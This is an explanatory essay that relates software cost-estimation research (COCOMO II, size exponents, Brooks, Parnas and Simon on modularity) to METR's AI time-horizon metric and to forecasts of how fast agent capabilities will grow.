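# How software project difficulty scales with size and duration, and what it implies for AI agents

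## Project size, effort, duration and the agent time horizon

Researchers in software cost estimation, who study how to predict the labour a program will take, have disagreed since the 1970s about whether a program twice as large takes twice the work, more than twice, or less. Forecasters of AI progress now have a version of the same disagreement. AI agents (language models with tools that let them write code, run it and react to the result) often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Forecasters want to know whether agents will progress from tasks that take people days to tasks that take months faster or slower than they progressed from minutes to hours.

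"Bigger", "longer" and "harder" mean different things when applied to software projects. A project's *size* is how much software it delivers, its *effort* is the total human labour it takes, and its *duration* is the calendar time from start to delivery. An AI agent's *time horizon* is measured in minutes or hours, but it is neither a project's duration nor the agent's own running time.

### Measuring size

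The obvious way to measure a program's size is to count its lines, usually in thousands (KLOC), but this requires rules for what to count. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000), which documents a cost model based on the one Barry Boehm published in 1981, includes a checklist for this. It counts logical statements and normally excludes test code, bought-in libraries and operating systems. The aim is to measure "the amount of intellectual work put into program development".

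Lines of code track functionality rather loosely, mainly because programming languages differ. By the manual's default ratios, functionality that takes 320 lines in basic assembly language takes 128 in C and 53 in Java. So by this measure, a team that delivers a payroll system in C has delivered about 2.4 times as much software as a team that delivers an identical system in Java.

Those ratios are lines per *function point*, a unit of size based on what a program does for its users, whatever the language. An analyst counts function points by listing the program's inputs, its outputs, its inquiries (inputs that trigger an immediate output), the internal files it maintains and the files it shares with other systems. The analyst grades each item as low, average or high in complexity, then scores it by type and grade. An average input or inquiry scores 4, an average output 5, an average shared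 file 7 and an average internal file 10. A small program for a lending library with ten inputs, five outputs, five inquiries and four internal files, all average, comes to 40 + 25 + 20 + 40 = 125 function points. At those ratios, that is 16,000 lines of C or about 6,600 lines of Java.

An analyst can count function points from the design documents, before any code exists, which helps anyone who has to quote a price. But the grading takes judgment, and the count covers only data that crosses the program's boundary or is stored in a file. A chess program has very few inputs and outputs but does a great deal of computation between them, most of which function points miss. An internal file also scores at most 15, however complicated it is. And because the weights reflect the relative effort of building each kind of function, this measure of size already includes some effort, which makes it harder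 to study how effort depends on size.

### Effort and duration

Estimators state effort in person-hours or person-months. Twelve person-months might be one person working for a year or four people working for three months. The effort is the same in both cases and the duration differs by a factor of four. (The arithmetic also supposes that the work divides cleanly among the four and that they lose no time keeping one another informed, which real teams cannot count on.)

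COCOMO II therefore has separate formulas for the two quantities. For a large project that is average in every other respect, with size in thousands of lines, they are:

effort in person-months = 2.94 × size^1.15

duration in months = 3.67 × effort^0.328

In a worked example from the USC Center for Software Engineering, a project of 100,000 lines takes 587 person-months of effort and about 30 months to complete, which implies an average staff of about 20. One person working alone, at the same total effort, would need 49 years. Duration grows roughly as the cube root of effort, so a project with eight times the effort takes about twice as long, with about four times the average staff. The same project can therefore be described as 30 months or 587 person-months of work, and comparing an AI agent's time horizon with one figure leads to a very different conclusion from comparing it with the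 other.

### The size exponent

The effort formula is one case of a more general one:

effort = a × size^b

The constant *a* depends on the units and on how productive the people are. The power *b*, called the *size exponent*, determines how effort grows with project size. If *b* is 1, effort is proportional to size. If *b* is above 1, each line takes more effort in a large project than in a small one, which economists call a diseconomy of scale. If *b* is below 1, each line takes less effort in a large project.

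Taking logarithms of both sides gives log effort = log a + b × log size, so projects that obey the formula fall along a straight line with slope b on a chart where both axes are logarithmic. People use the formula because real projects plotted this way can be "sort-of reasonably fitted by a straight line", as The Shape of Code's post *Uncertainty in data causes inconsistent models to be fitted* puts it. The formula summarises these data points and doesn't rest on a theory of how programmers work.

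Small differences in b add up over a wide range of sizes:

| Size exponent b | Effort when size doubles | Effort when size grows tenfold | Effort when size grows a hundredfold | Effort per line after tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | × 1.87 | × 7.9 | × 63 | × 0.79 |
| 1.0 | × 2.00 | × 10 | × 100 | × 1.00 |
| 1.1 | × 2.14 | × 12.6 | × 158 | × 1.26 |
| 1.2 | × 2.30 | × 15.8 | × 251 | × 1.58 |

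The rows barely differ over one doubling, so a researcher whose projects are all of similar size will struggle to tell them apart. Over a hundredfold range, the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of four. The exponents researchers have fitted vary more widely than these rows. The Shape of Code puts them between 0.6 and 1.5 over some forty years of attempts, so a project ten times larger would take between 4 and 32 times the work.

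### The time horizon

METR, a Berkeley research non-profit that tests AI systems, chose human working time as a scale for comparing very weak agents with very strong ones. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined an AI system's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the system completes with a 50% success rate.

The study started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take seconds. In one 56-minute task, the solver has to infer conversion rules from examples and write a program that converts data from one format to another. In one of the eight-hour tasks, the solver has to write custom code for graphics chips to make a tool for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster. Every task has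 written instructions and an automatic scorer.

METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts (an average suited to ratios, by which one hour and four hours average to two hours). The agent then attempts each task several times, and each attempt is scored as a pass or a fail.

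The last step is to fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of task length. In a research note of March 2026, METR (2026) gives the formula, which one can rearrange as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's length in human time and the statistician finds the values of h and β that best match the agent's results. When t equals h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The other parameter, β, controls how steeply success falls away on longer tasks. Suppose an agent has h = 2 hours and β = 1. It has a 50% chance on a two-hour task, 80% on a half-hour task and 20% on an eight-hour task. Its *80% time horizon* is therefore 30 minutes. For the agents in the original paper, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons about a fifth as long as the 50% ones.

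Nguyen and Fithian (2026) generalize the definition in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. The horizon at success rate q is the human time at which the agent's success curve, averaged over some population of tasks, falls to q. The same agent can therefore have different horizons for different populations of tasks. Calculating a horizon doesn't involve calendar dates. The well-known trend line comes from plotting each agent's horizon against its release date, and the *doubling time* is how long the best horizon takes to double along that line (about seven months in the original paper).

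### What an hour of time horizon means

METR publishes its measurements in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that also discusses misreadings of them at length. An agent's time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. Probably the most common misreading is that an agent with a two-hour horizon can run by itself for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

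The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the rate on an individual task can be far from it. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Length alone leaves out a lot of what makes a task hard for an agent.

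METR's measure of a task's length depends on whom it times. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained and times people who have little or no background in them, much like a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who knows the code can be far quicker. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with maintainers on real fixes to METR's own software, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. A fix that takes a maintainer an hour could therefore be a full day's task or more on METR's scale.

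METR uses *task* to mean a coherent piece of work that nobody could trivially split into independent parts. It would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. Its example of a long task is debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. By the same rule, a 587-person-month project need not be a 587-person-month task. Some of the project may divide into largely independent pieces, and people disagree about how much.

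The human times are less reliable for longer tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. METR's March analysis suggests that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, and 80% of single timed attempts within a factor of three. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she did not take the specific figure for a leading model literally, partly for this reason.

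Uncertainty in how long tasks take people seems to affect the time horizons more than their doubling time. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time shifted by less than 10% in every variant tried. The author could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the trend itself. METR has since added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which covers the November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving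 rapidly*.

### Human effort as the unit

In METR's tests, one person does each task, so effort and duration are the same. They differ on projects that need a team, and effort is the measure that extends the scale to those projects. A horizon of "one month" means a month of one person's labour (167 working hours in the original paper), and a longer one would run into person-years.

This has a consequence that is easy to miss. Suppose the size exponent is 1.2. A program ten times as large as another then takes people 15.8 times the effort, so it sits 15.8 times further along METR's scale, not ten times. Whatever makes large projects disproportionately expensive for humans has already stretched the ruler. To argue that agents' horizons must grow more slowly *because* large projects cost humans more per line would be to count the same difficulty twice. (It is in the ruler only if the task lengths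 are right, though. Where METR relied on an estimate, the diseconomy is there only if the person estimating remembered to include it.)

The horizon's growth could slow if difficulty for agents rises faster than human effort. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how a task's difficulty for AI systems depends on the time it takes humans. They found that difficulty rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it barely changes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The tasks in their data stop at about 30 hours, and they see no reason in advance to expect longer tasks to follow the same relation.

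The question for agents is therefore whether, as tasks grow from days to months of human effort, each doubling of effort adds as much difficulty as the previous one, or more, or less, rather than whether b is above 1.

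## The case that large projects are disproportionately hard and agent progress should slow

The best-known argument that large programs are disproportionately hard comes from Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986), Brooks argued that buildings and cars contain many copies of the same parts, but programs mostly don't, because programmers merge similar pieces of code into one subroutine. A larger program therefore has more distinct parts. The parts also interact, so "the complexity of the whole increases much more than linearly".

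Brooks traced many problems of big projects to this complexity. Team members struggle to explain the design to one another. Nobody can list all the states the program might get into, so bugs survive. New features have side effects in distant code, and when someone leaves, the replacement has an enormous amount to learn. Some of the complexity comes from having to fit other people's systems, which differ only because different people designed them. Redesigning the program can't remove that part.

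Brooks didn't measure how fast complexity grows. A common way to estimate it is to count the pairs of parts that could interact. A system with n parts has n(n−1)/2 pairs, so 5 parts make 10 pairs, 50 make 1,225 and 500 make 124,750. Each of these tenfold increases in parts multiplies the number of pairs by more than 100.

The formula works for people too. In Brooks's earlier book, *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), it gives the cost of communication when every part of a job needs separate coordination with every other part. Three workers then need three times as much pairwise communication as two, and four need six times as much. (This is part of his case against adding staff to a late project.)

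The pair count sets an upper limit on how fast effort grows with size. If effort were proportional to the number of pairs, the size exponent would be about 2, and a program ten times larger would take a hundred times the work. Researchers have fitted exponents well below 2 to real projects, so most possible pairs must add little or no work.

Software economists make a more modest claim, which is only that the exponent is above 1. InformIT's *Trends in Software Economics*, a chapter from a book by Walker Royce and co-authors, contrasts software with most manufacturing: "the more software you build, the greater the cost per unit item". The chapter simplifies Boehm's cost model to

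effort = team × tools × complexity^process

where complexity is roughly the program's size, and the exponent reflects how well a way of working spares developers from overhead. On this account the exponent can fall when people organise themselves better, and Royce and his co-authors thought leading organisations were already managing it. Brooks thought complexity was part of what software is. The difference matters for agents. They might escape a diseconomy that comes from meetings and handovers, but not one that comes from the program itself.

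### Why long projects might be harder for agents than for people

None of this yet implies that agent progress will slow, because the time horizon measures tasks by how long they take humans and so already includes the extra time large projects take. Sceptics need reasons why long projects are harder for agents than the human hours alone would suggest.

One possible reason long projects are disproportionately hard is that their goals are vague. METR's tasks come with written instructions and an automatic scorer, but someone who commissions a large system can't supply either. Brooks thought the hardest single part of building software was deciding precisely what to build. He argued that "the client does not know what he wants" and cannot know before trying some versions of the product. An agent could therefore follow its instructions perfectly for six months and still deliver something nobody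 wants.

Early mistakes are also hard to fix, because developers build on them before anyone notices. The computer scientist David Parnas recalled two teams that shared a data format. The format changed, and the resulting fault surfaced only when the teams combined their work. Agents can also lose track of why they made a decision. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI, described this happening with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. After replacing its record of a long session with a summary, it would often undo an optimisation that had taken effort to find, because the summary left out the reason for it.

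The most quantitative argument concerns training. AI companies train agents partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. On a long task, the score arrives very late. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calculated how little information such a late score provides.

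Ord compared reinforcement learning with *pre-training*, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. In pre-training, the model gets feedback after every token, which late in the process provides perhaps 3 bits of information. A pass-or-fail score in reinforcement learning provides at most one bit, however long the attempt. Ord guessed that OpenAI's o3 model wrote around a million tokens per attempt on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. The model would then get something like a million times less information per token than in pre-training.

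If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the length of the task, each doubling of length halves the feedback per token. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman on month-long projects: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to ..." The pass/fail score is worth a full bit only if the agent succeeds half the time. At a 10% success rate it is worth 0.47 bits, and at 1% only 0.08, because a failure that was already expected adds little information. An agent just starting on month-long projects would be near the bottom of that range.

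Examples of long projects are also scarce. Patel made this point about agents that operate a computer through its screen, which had no large stock of recorded examples to learn from. He quoted the startup Mechanize, which compared the situation to training GPT-4 on only the text that existed in 1980. The shortage must get worse as projects get longer, because two thousand hours of human work can supply two thousand one-hour examples but only one example of a project that takes a person a year.

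These arguments leave it unclear how much agent progress should slow. Ord noted that one bit is the most information a score can contain, not a measure of what the model learns. A scorer can give partial credit, although he doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Knowing whether a plan worked is also more useful than knowing the exact wording of an online comment, and reinforcement learning had already succeeded at mathematics and programming. Ord's best guess was that it makes models very good at whatever they practise but adds little breadth. If he is right, agents will get good at long projects only if developers build training tasks that resemble those projects.

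Growth in computing power can also support longer attempts, at least for a while. Patel estimated that the computing used to train leading models grows more than fourfold a year, which means it doubles in slightly under six months. In METR's original trend, the time horizon doubled about every seven months. If tokens per attempt grow in step with the horizon, and the share of computing spent on reinforcement learning stays constant, a company can run about as many full-length attempts each year as it could the year before. By that rough arithmetic, late feedback needn't slow the trend until the growth in computing slows, which Patel expected to happen by the end of the decade.

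### What the sceptics predict

In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2028 an AI would do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing missing invoices, as well as a competent manager could in a week. He also gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person does. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the forecast *AI 2027*, replied that at the growth rates he expected, going from week-long to month-long horizons would take less than a year. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought agents' real weaknesses were judging their own work and learning from few examples. He regarded both as matters of degree, and both were improving.

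Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that artificial general intelligence was about a decade away. When asked why nobody yet used agents as they would an employee or an intern, he said "they just don't work", as quoted on Simon Willison's blog. Agents now often complete a day's work, so that description is out of date, but his forecast could still be right.

Ord (2025) expected a slowdown for a related reason. In *How well does RL scale?*, he argued that reinforcement learning helps mainly by letting models think for longer, and that its poor returns mean longer timelines. In the paper version, he estimated that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times as much computing to answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the data behind this estimate are thin, and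 that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly.

Patel has since changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AIs to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027, largely because AI has advanced so fast in subjects where a computer can check the answer. Feedback is easiest to get in those subjects, so the advance is weaker evidence about projects with vague goals than about mathematics. Patel argues that AI will make similar progress in AI research, and that automating this research will speed up everything else. But in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still holds that models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

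Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, still expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%.

These are dates for broad abilities, so they don't translate directly into doubling times for the horizon. Horizons on well-specified software tasks could keep doubling at the present rate even if Erdil's 2040 date is right, provided most of the delay comes from other kinds of work.

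### The reply from modular design

The classic reply to Brooks is older than his essay. It is that a good designer can arrange a large system so that most pairs of parts never interact. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, illustrated the advantage with two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have a thousand parts each. Whenever the phone rings, an unfinished assembly falls apart. Tempus builds each watch in one go and has to start again after every call. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and makes the watch from ten of the larger units, so a call costs only a few parts' work. With a 1% chance of a call while adding each part, Simon calculated that Tempus would take about four thousand times as long per watch. (His arithmetic is a little rough, and an exact calculation gives about two thousand.)

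Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. Cubicles in the same room reach the same temperature within hours, while separate rooms take days to do so. One can therefore study each room over a few hours as if the others didn't exist, and over days the rooms affect one another only through their average temperatures.

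The same structure greatly reduces the pair count. Suppose a designer groups a program's parts into modules of ten, then groups the modules in tens, and so on, with each group acting as a single part at the next level up. The third column below shows how many pairs remain. The last column adds back 1% of the pairs that cross module boundaries, to represent a design whose modules are not fully isolated.

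| Parts | All possible pairs | Pairs in nested groups of ten | Nested groups with 1% leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,225 | 235 | 245 |
| 500 | 124,750 | 2,485 | 3,710 |
| 5,000 | 12,497,500 | 24,985 | 149,735 |

With perfect nesting, a program with ten times the parts has almost exactly ten times the pairs, so this source of disproportion disappears. But with a small leak, going from 500 parts to 5,000 multiplies the figure in the last column by 40. To keep the total in proportion to size, designers would have to reduce the fraction that leaks as systems grow.

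Parnas, in *On the Criteria to be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), gave programmers a way to choose the groups. Each module should hide one design decision that is likely to change, so that programmers working on other modules never rely on it. He compared two designs for a small indexing program. In the first, each processing step was a module, and changing how the program stored lines of text would have meant altering every module. In the second, only the storage module would have needed to change.

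Brooks had run OS/360 on the opposite principle, giving every programmer a copy of the project workbook, which grew to more than 10,000 pages. In 1975 he called Parnas's idea a "recipe for disaster", but in *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years* (1995) he conceded that "Parnas was right, and I was wrong". His one remaining reservation was that programmers who can't see inside a module may misunderstand what it does, which causes bugs.

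### What modular design leaves unsolved

Somebody still has to find a nearly decomposable design, and Simon noted that such systems are "vanishingly few" among all those one can imagine. They are common in nature because systems built from stable parts have time to evolve, but a software team can't wait for evolution to produce one. Brooks thought great designers were rare and that the gap between them and average ones approached a factor of ten.

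Requirements also change, and hiding a decision helps only if the designer predicted that the decision would change. The designers of a payroll system might assume a single currency. If the company later opens an office abroad, the developers may have to alter every module that handles an amount of money, even if the original design separated those modules neatly. Brooks thought all successful software faces such changes, because users who like a program find new uses for it and because it outlives the machines it first ran on.

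Modular design can turn much of a large project into short, well-specified pieces that a developer can test immediately, and agents are already good at those. But someone still has to decide where the boundaries between the pieces should go, and this is where the sceptics' case is strongest. A designer may wait years to learn whether those decisions were sound, so training feedback is slowest for this skill. AI companies might shorten the wait by having agents build a system and then giving them several years' worth of changed requirements in a few days, but the changes would have to be as surprising as the ones real customers ask for.

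## The case that long projects are chains of shorter tasks and agent progress should speed up

If developers can divide most of a large project into short pieces, an agent may not need a year-long time horizon to do a year's work. This is one reason to expect agents to progress faster as tasks get longer. Some forecasters also argue that anyone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one. Others point out that an AI able to do everything people can do would have an unlimited time horizon, which steady doubling could never produce.

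### Dividing a project into shorter tasks

In March 2026, Cotra argued that longer tasks are easier to divide. Nobody can usefully split an hour spent debugging one failing test, because each step depends on the result of the last. Writing a simple browser game takes about eight hours and divides a little better, but whoever writes the rules keeps needing to know how the graphics work, so one person alone will probably finish sooner. In a month-long task, one person can build a checkout page while another builds the inventory panel, and writing down a design first may help. Companies nearly always can and should split projects of several person-years.

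Most big software projects might therefore be collections of tasks that each take a few weeks, much as a hundred-question arithmetic test is a hundred tasks of thirty seconds each. A mathematician who spends a year on one conjecture may be an exception. If an extreme version of this is true, agents that can consistently complete 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Some agents would spend their working week dividing up the project and others would do the pieces. With good enough written records, no agent would have to understand the whole project.

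Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work. Human teams keep records too, and they still benefit a lot when everyone understands the wider project. She suggests that dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for people without that understanding to carry it out might be a two-month task. Two months is about 330 working hours, far beyond an agent with an 80-hour horizon.

If planning always took a third as long as the project, an agent would need a 20-month horizon to plan a five-year project. Dividing the work would then let agents take on projects three times longer than their horizon, a gain of about 1.6 horizon doublings, but project length would grow no faster than the horizon. Growth would speed up only if planning took a smaller share of the work as projects got larger, or if agents could divide up the planning too. Cotra's two-month figure is an illustration, and she gives no data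 on how the share changes with size.

The agents doing the pieces also have to be reliable. A working year of 2,000 hours divides into 25 pieces of 80 hours. With an independent 50% chance of success on each piece, agents would get all 25 right the first time about once in 34 million tries. Even at 99% per piece, they would manage it only 78% of the time. But if agents can tell which pieces have failed and redo them, a 50% success rate would mean an average of two attempts per piece, or 50 in all, which may be affordable because agents are cheap.

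This may be why the most impressive examples so far are programs that a computer can check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes demonstrations of agents completing such tasks, some of which would take people months to years. Cotra's own examples, including a C compiler and a port of a large game, also had very precise specifications. These examples show that agents can finish a great deal of work when someone has already said exactly what the result should do, but they provide less evidence that agents can decide how to divide up a vaguer project.

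Commenters on *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, had a similar argument about mathematics. One said that long projects, such as proving Fermat's Last Theorem, almost always split into subtasks that don't require the full context. Another replied that finding the right split is often the hard part, and that an AI that reasoned like an average undergraduate, only vastly faster, might match one year of a mathematician's work but probably not fifty.

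### Measuring tasks by team time

If large projects divide well, the hours one person would need overstate how hard they are. One of Cotra's colleagues at METR therefore proposed measuring a task by the calendar time a large human team would take. The two measures were very similar for the tasks then in METR's suite, which ran up to about 20 hours. They differ much more on bigger projects, such as COCOMO II's 100,000-line example, which would take a team 30 months and one person 49 years.

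Cotra wrote that if her colleague is right, horizons in solo time "should start going super-exponential about now". COCOMO II gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. In that model, a project with twice the duration takes about eight times the effort, so one doubling of team time corresponds to three doublings of solo time. An agent whose team-time horizon doubled every six months would double its solo-time horizon every two months.

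That is a big acceleration, but it wouldn't continue indefinitely. Growth would speed up as tasks became large enough for teams, then settle at the faster rate. (COCOMO II describes teams on a normal schedule. A much larger team might finish sooner, which would make the effect stronger.)

METR (2026) describes the time horizon as counting only *serial* human labour, so what people can conclude from agents completing a large project depends on the measure they use. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disagree about how to count time on tasks that many people do in parallel, among other things.

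### Whether longer projects need new skills

Kokotajlo made an early version of the skills argument in March 2025, in a comment on the LessWrong post *METR: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. He asked readers to imagine AIs that can do ten-year tasks with near-perfect reliability but can't do 160-year tasks. It seemed absurd to him that the four doublings in between would take another two years. He suggested that each doubling might take 10% less time than the last, and he and a colleague calculated that this would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2028.

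The colleague was Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote the scenario. In the AXRP podcast episode *50 – Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he explained the idea in terms of "long-horizon agency", meaning skills such as planning, breaking down a problem, noticing mistakes and changing approach when one isn't working. He thinks an AI has to learn a lot of unrelated things to get from one-minute tasks to five-minute tasks, but mostly has to improve a little at long-horizon agency to get from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks. That improvement helps with many kinds of task and at many points within each one. He said he had struggled to write this down in a way that was "really formally sound".

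The available measurements don't show the effect. If longer tasks needed fewer new skills, difficulty for AI systems plotted against the logarithm of human time should flatten out for the longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates are still rising steadily at about 30 hours, where their data stop. But this is weak evidence against Lifland, who expects the effect to become substantial only for tasks of weeks to months. In his experience of programming, a four-month project involves much more planning and correction than a one-month project, while a four-hour task isn't so different from a one-hour one.

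Part of the argument's appeal probably comes from experience with people. Employers hire someone for years after a week's trial because people who do well for a week usually go on doing well. Short tests have been a poorer guide to whether an AI could do the whole job. A week's trial also can't show whether a developer's designs hold up over the years, so an agent could be excellent at week-long tasks without having learned to design well. The argument is therefore more convincing for the step from 100 years to 500 than for the step from a week to a year, which is the one that matters for forecasts of the next few years.

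### Whether the time horizon must become infinite

Kwa and colleagues included the infinite-horizon argument in an appendix to METR's original paper. Suppose an AI has at least an 80% success rate on tasks of every length that expert humans can complete. Its 80% horizon is then infinite, because no task is long enough to bring its success rate below 80%. An exponentially growing horizon is finite on every date, so if anyone ever builds such an AI, the horizon must at some point have grown faster than exponentially.

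The mathematics is fine, but the conclusion holds only if current methods will lead to such an AI. Somebody who doubts that they will can accept the mathematics and still expect the horizon to stay finite. The argument also isn't obviously a reason to expect AGI sooner. A forecaster who used to think a ten-year horizon would be enough for AGI, and now thinks AGI needs an infinite one, has added a requirement and should, if anything, expect AGI later.

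An agent that occasionally makes mistakes it can't recover from will also have a finite horizon. Suppose it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making such a mistake in each hour of a task. Its chance of finishing a task of t hours is then 0.9999^t, which falls to one half at about 6,900 hours, or three and a half working years. Making the agent ten times more careful gives it a horizon ten times longer, but only an error rate of exactly zero gives it an infinite one. (Hazard-rate models of agents, which treat failure as a risk per unit of task length, start from the same idea.)

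A fast enough AI might get around this by trying repeatedly. If it worked 100 times as fast as a person, it could make 100 full attempts in the time a person needs for one. If each independent attempt had a 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 87% of the time. But this only helps if the AI can recognise which attempt succeeded, and if the attempts don't all fail for the same reason, such as misunderstanding what the client wants.

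The definition also has a problem, because METR's human times come only from people who succeeded. Daniel Filan, AXRP's host, who worked at METR at the time of the recording, gave the example of tasks that one person in 10,000 can do in an hour. An AI that succeeds on 30% of these tasks is vastly better at them than people are, yet its 50% horizon on them is less than an hour. By this measure, an AI could outperform people at everything and still have a finite horizon. Lifland agreed that the definition has odd consequences. He prefers to imagine a suitable person who always finishes eventually, and to count the AI as successful only if it is at least as efficient as that person.

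The argument makes a prediction that METR could check. The success curve that METR fits to each agent falls towards zero on long enough tasks, but an infinite horizon would require the success rate to level off above 50%. Lifland expects the curve's slope to become gentler as agents approach that point, although he said this was "maybe not happening yet". He thinks the horizon will start growing faster well before it becomes infinite, because a sudden jump from steady doubling to infinity would be strange. That is a reasonable guess, but nothing in the infinite-horizon argument implies when the speed-up should begin.

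### The AI Futures Project's parameter d

The AI Futures Project represents all this in its forecasting model with a single number, *d*. In the model, an AI's horizon depends on its *effective compute*, which is the computing power used to train it, adjusted for improvements in algorithms and data. Each doubling of the horizon takes d times as many tenfold increases in effective compute as the previous doubling did. If effective compute grows at a steady exponential rate, each doubling also takes d times as long. When the first doubling takes a time T,

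time for n doublings = T × (1 + d + d² + … + d^(n−1)) = T × (1 − d^n)/(1 − d)

When d is 1, n doublings take n × T in total, so growth is exponential. When d is above 1, growth is subexponential. When d is below 1, the total time never exceeds T/(1 − d), however many doublings there are, so the horizon becomes infinite at time T/(1 − d). The table below starts from a horizon of eight hours and assumes the first doubling takes four months.

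| d | Months to a one-year horizon (8 doublings) | Months to a 1,000-year horizon (18 doublings) | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 19 | 25 | 27 |
| 0.92 | 24 | 39 | 50 |
| 0.99 | 31 | 66 | 400 |
| 1.00 | 32 | 72 | never |
| 1.08 | 43 | 150 | never |

The choice of d hardly affects the first few doublings. After 11 months, the horizon would be about 64 hours with d = 0.92 and 54 hours with d = 1. METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, which is too wide to distinguish these horizons, so forecasters have to choose d before measurements can show whether they chose well.

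The formula also has the odd property that the date of an infinite horizon doesn't depend on the starting horizon. An agent starting from one second would reach an infinite horizon on the same date as one starting from eight hours, if the first doubling took four months for both. The modelers reply that doubling time should depend on the horizon an agent has reached, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling.

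For the original *AI 2027* forecast, Lifland gave superexponential growth a 45% chance, exponential growth 45% and subexponential growth 10%. For the superexponential case he set d at 0.9, a value he later described on AXRP as crude. He now gives superexponential growth a 90% chance, and the newer model has a median d of 0.92. At that value, going from a one-year to a two-year horizon takes about 40% as much progress in effective compute as going from one hour to two.

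To choose the newer value, Lifland wrote down how hard he thought various jumps in horizon would be, without looking at what they implied for d, and then looked for a d that roughly matched. No single value matched well, because the formula speeds growth up too much at short horizons relative to long ones, compared with his guesses. He also gave a little weight to how well the model fits past horizons, but was uneasy about it, because his belief in eventual superexponential growth doesn't depend much on those data. So d mostly reflects one person's judgement about the skills argument, and the infinite-horizon argument is the reason for thinking d must eventually be below 1.

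### What d does to the forecasts

With the default settings of the version released in December 2025, raising d from 0.92 to 1 delayed the predicted arrival of superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With settings chosen to reproduce the *AI 2027* scenario, raising d from 0.85 to 1 delayed it from December 2027 to November 2034.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) makes this sensitivity one of its main criticisms. Changing d could move the arrival of an *automated coder* from 2028 to 2049. An automated coder is an AI good enough that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The paper suggests that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to pin d down, and offers a model with 8 parameters instead of the AI Futures Project's 33. METR's January note accepts that there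 is a good argument for an infinite horizon, but says there is little data on exactly how superexponential the growth will be.

Lifland mostly agrees. Filan asked him whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past data equally well and put the infinite horizon in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland called this "an unavoidable problem currently" and said it would remain one until forecasters found a trend and agreed on how to extrapolate it.

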